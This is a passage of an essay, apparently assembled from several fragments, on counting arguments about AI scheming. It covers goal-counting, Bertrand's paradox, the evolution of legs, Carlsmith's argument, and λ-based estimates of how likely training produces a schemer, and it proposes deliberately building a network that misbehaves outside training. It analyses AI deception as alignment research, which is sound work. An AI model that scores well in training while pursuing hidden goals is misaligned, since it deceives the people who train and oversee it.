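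Commenters on the essay later discuss the coin-collecting agent. One points out that the agent learned the simpler rule of going to the coin, although astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the few levels with a displaced coin. Another answers that even when rules are weighted by how strongly networks favour them, far more of the rules that fit the data do something unwanted than do what the developers intend. The first then asks why this argument does not also rule out image recognition and helpful chatbots, which work. They disagree about which rules have the most parameter volume, and this cannot be settled by counting goals.

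*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) discusses Joseph Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose the midpoint along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint anywhere in the disc. Counting goals is similar, since the result depends on how we divide up the possible goals, and there are many ways to do that. For a network's weights, the obvious choice is the known distribution from which programmers draw the starting values. When training continues from a pretrained model, the starting point is that model instead.

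A commenter on the same post expects that, of all the possible weight settings that would make a gigantic language model superintelligent, almost none would make it friendly. The post's author applies the same counting argument to DNA. Most genomes that would make an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce legless blobs of brain, but real animals that clever have legs because selection favoured legs.

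Free fitness describes the evolution of legs well. Legs reduced entropy, but they raised log fitness by more than ΔS/ν. Friendliness could be selected in the same way only if friendly AIs scored better in training, but a successful schemer scores just as well. The example of legs is therefore a good reply to a claim about random networks, but it does not answer Carlsmith's argument.

The estimates of 25% and 0.1% differ by 5.8 in log odds. According to the formula, after a million samples a difference of 1 in λ changes the log odds by 13.8, so a difference of 0.42 in λ would account for the whole disagreement. A single constrained weight can add ½ to λ. If researchers knew λ for the schemer and for the honest network, the posterior probability of scheming would usually be close to 0 or 1. An estimate in between mostly reflects uncertainty about which of the two has the smaller λ, and about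 whether SGD follows the posterior at all.

Researchers could try to measure the difference directly by training two copies of a network to the same loss on the same data, one of them built to misbehave outside training, and estimating λ for each with identical sampler settings. But a schemer built on purpose may occupy a different region of parameter space from one that ordinary training would find.
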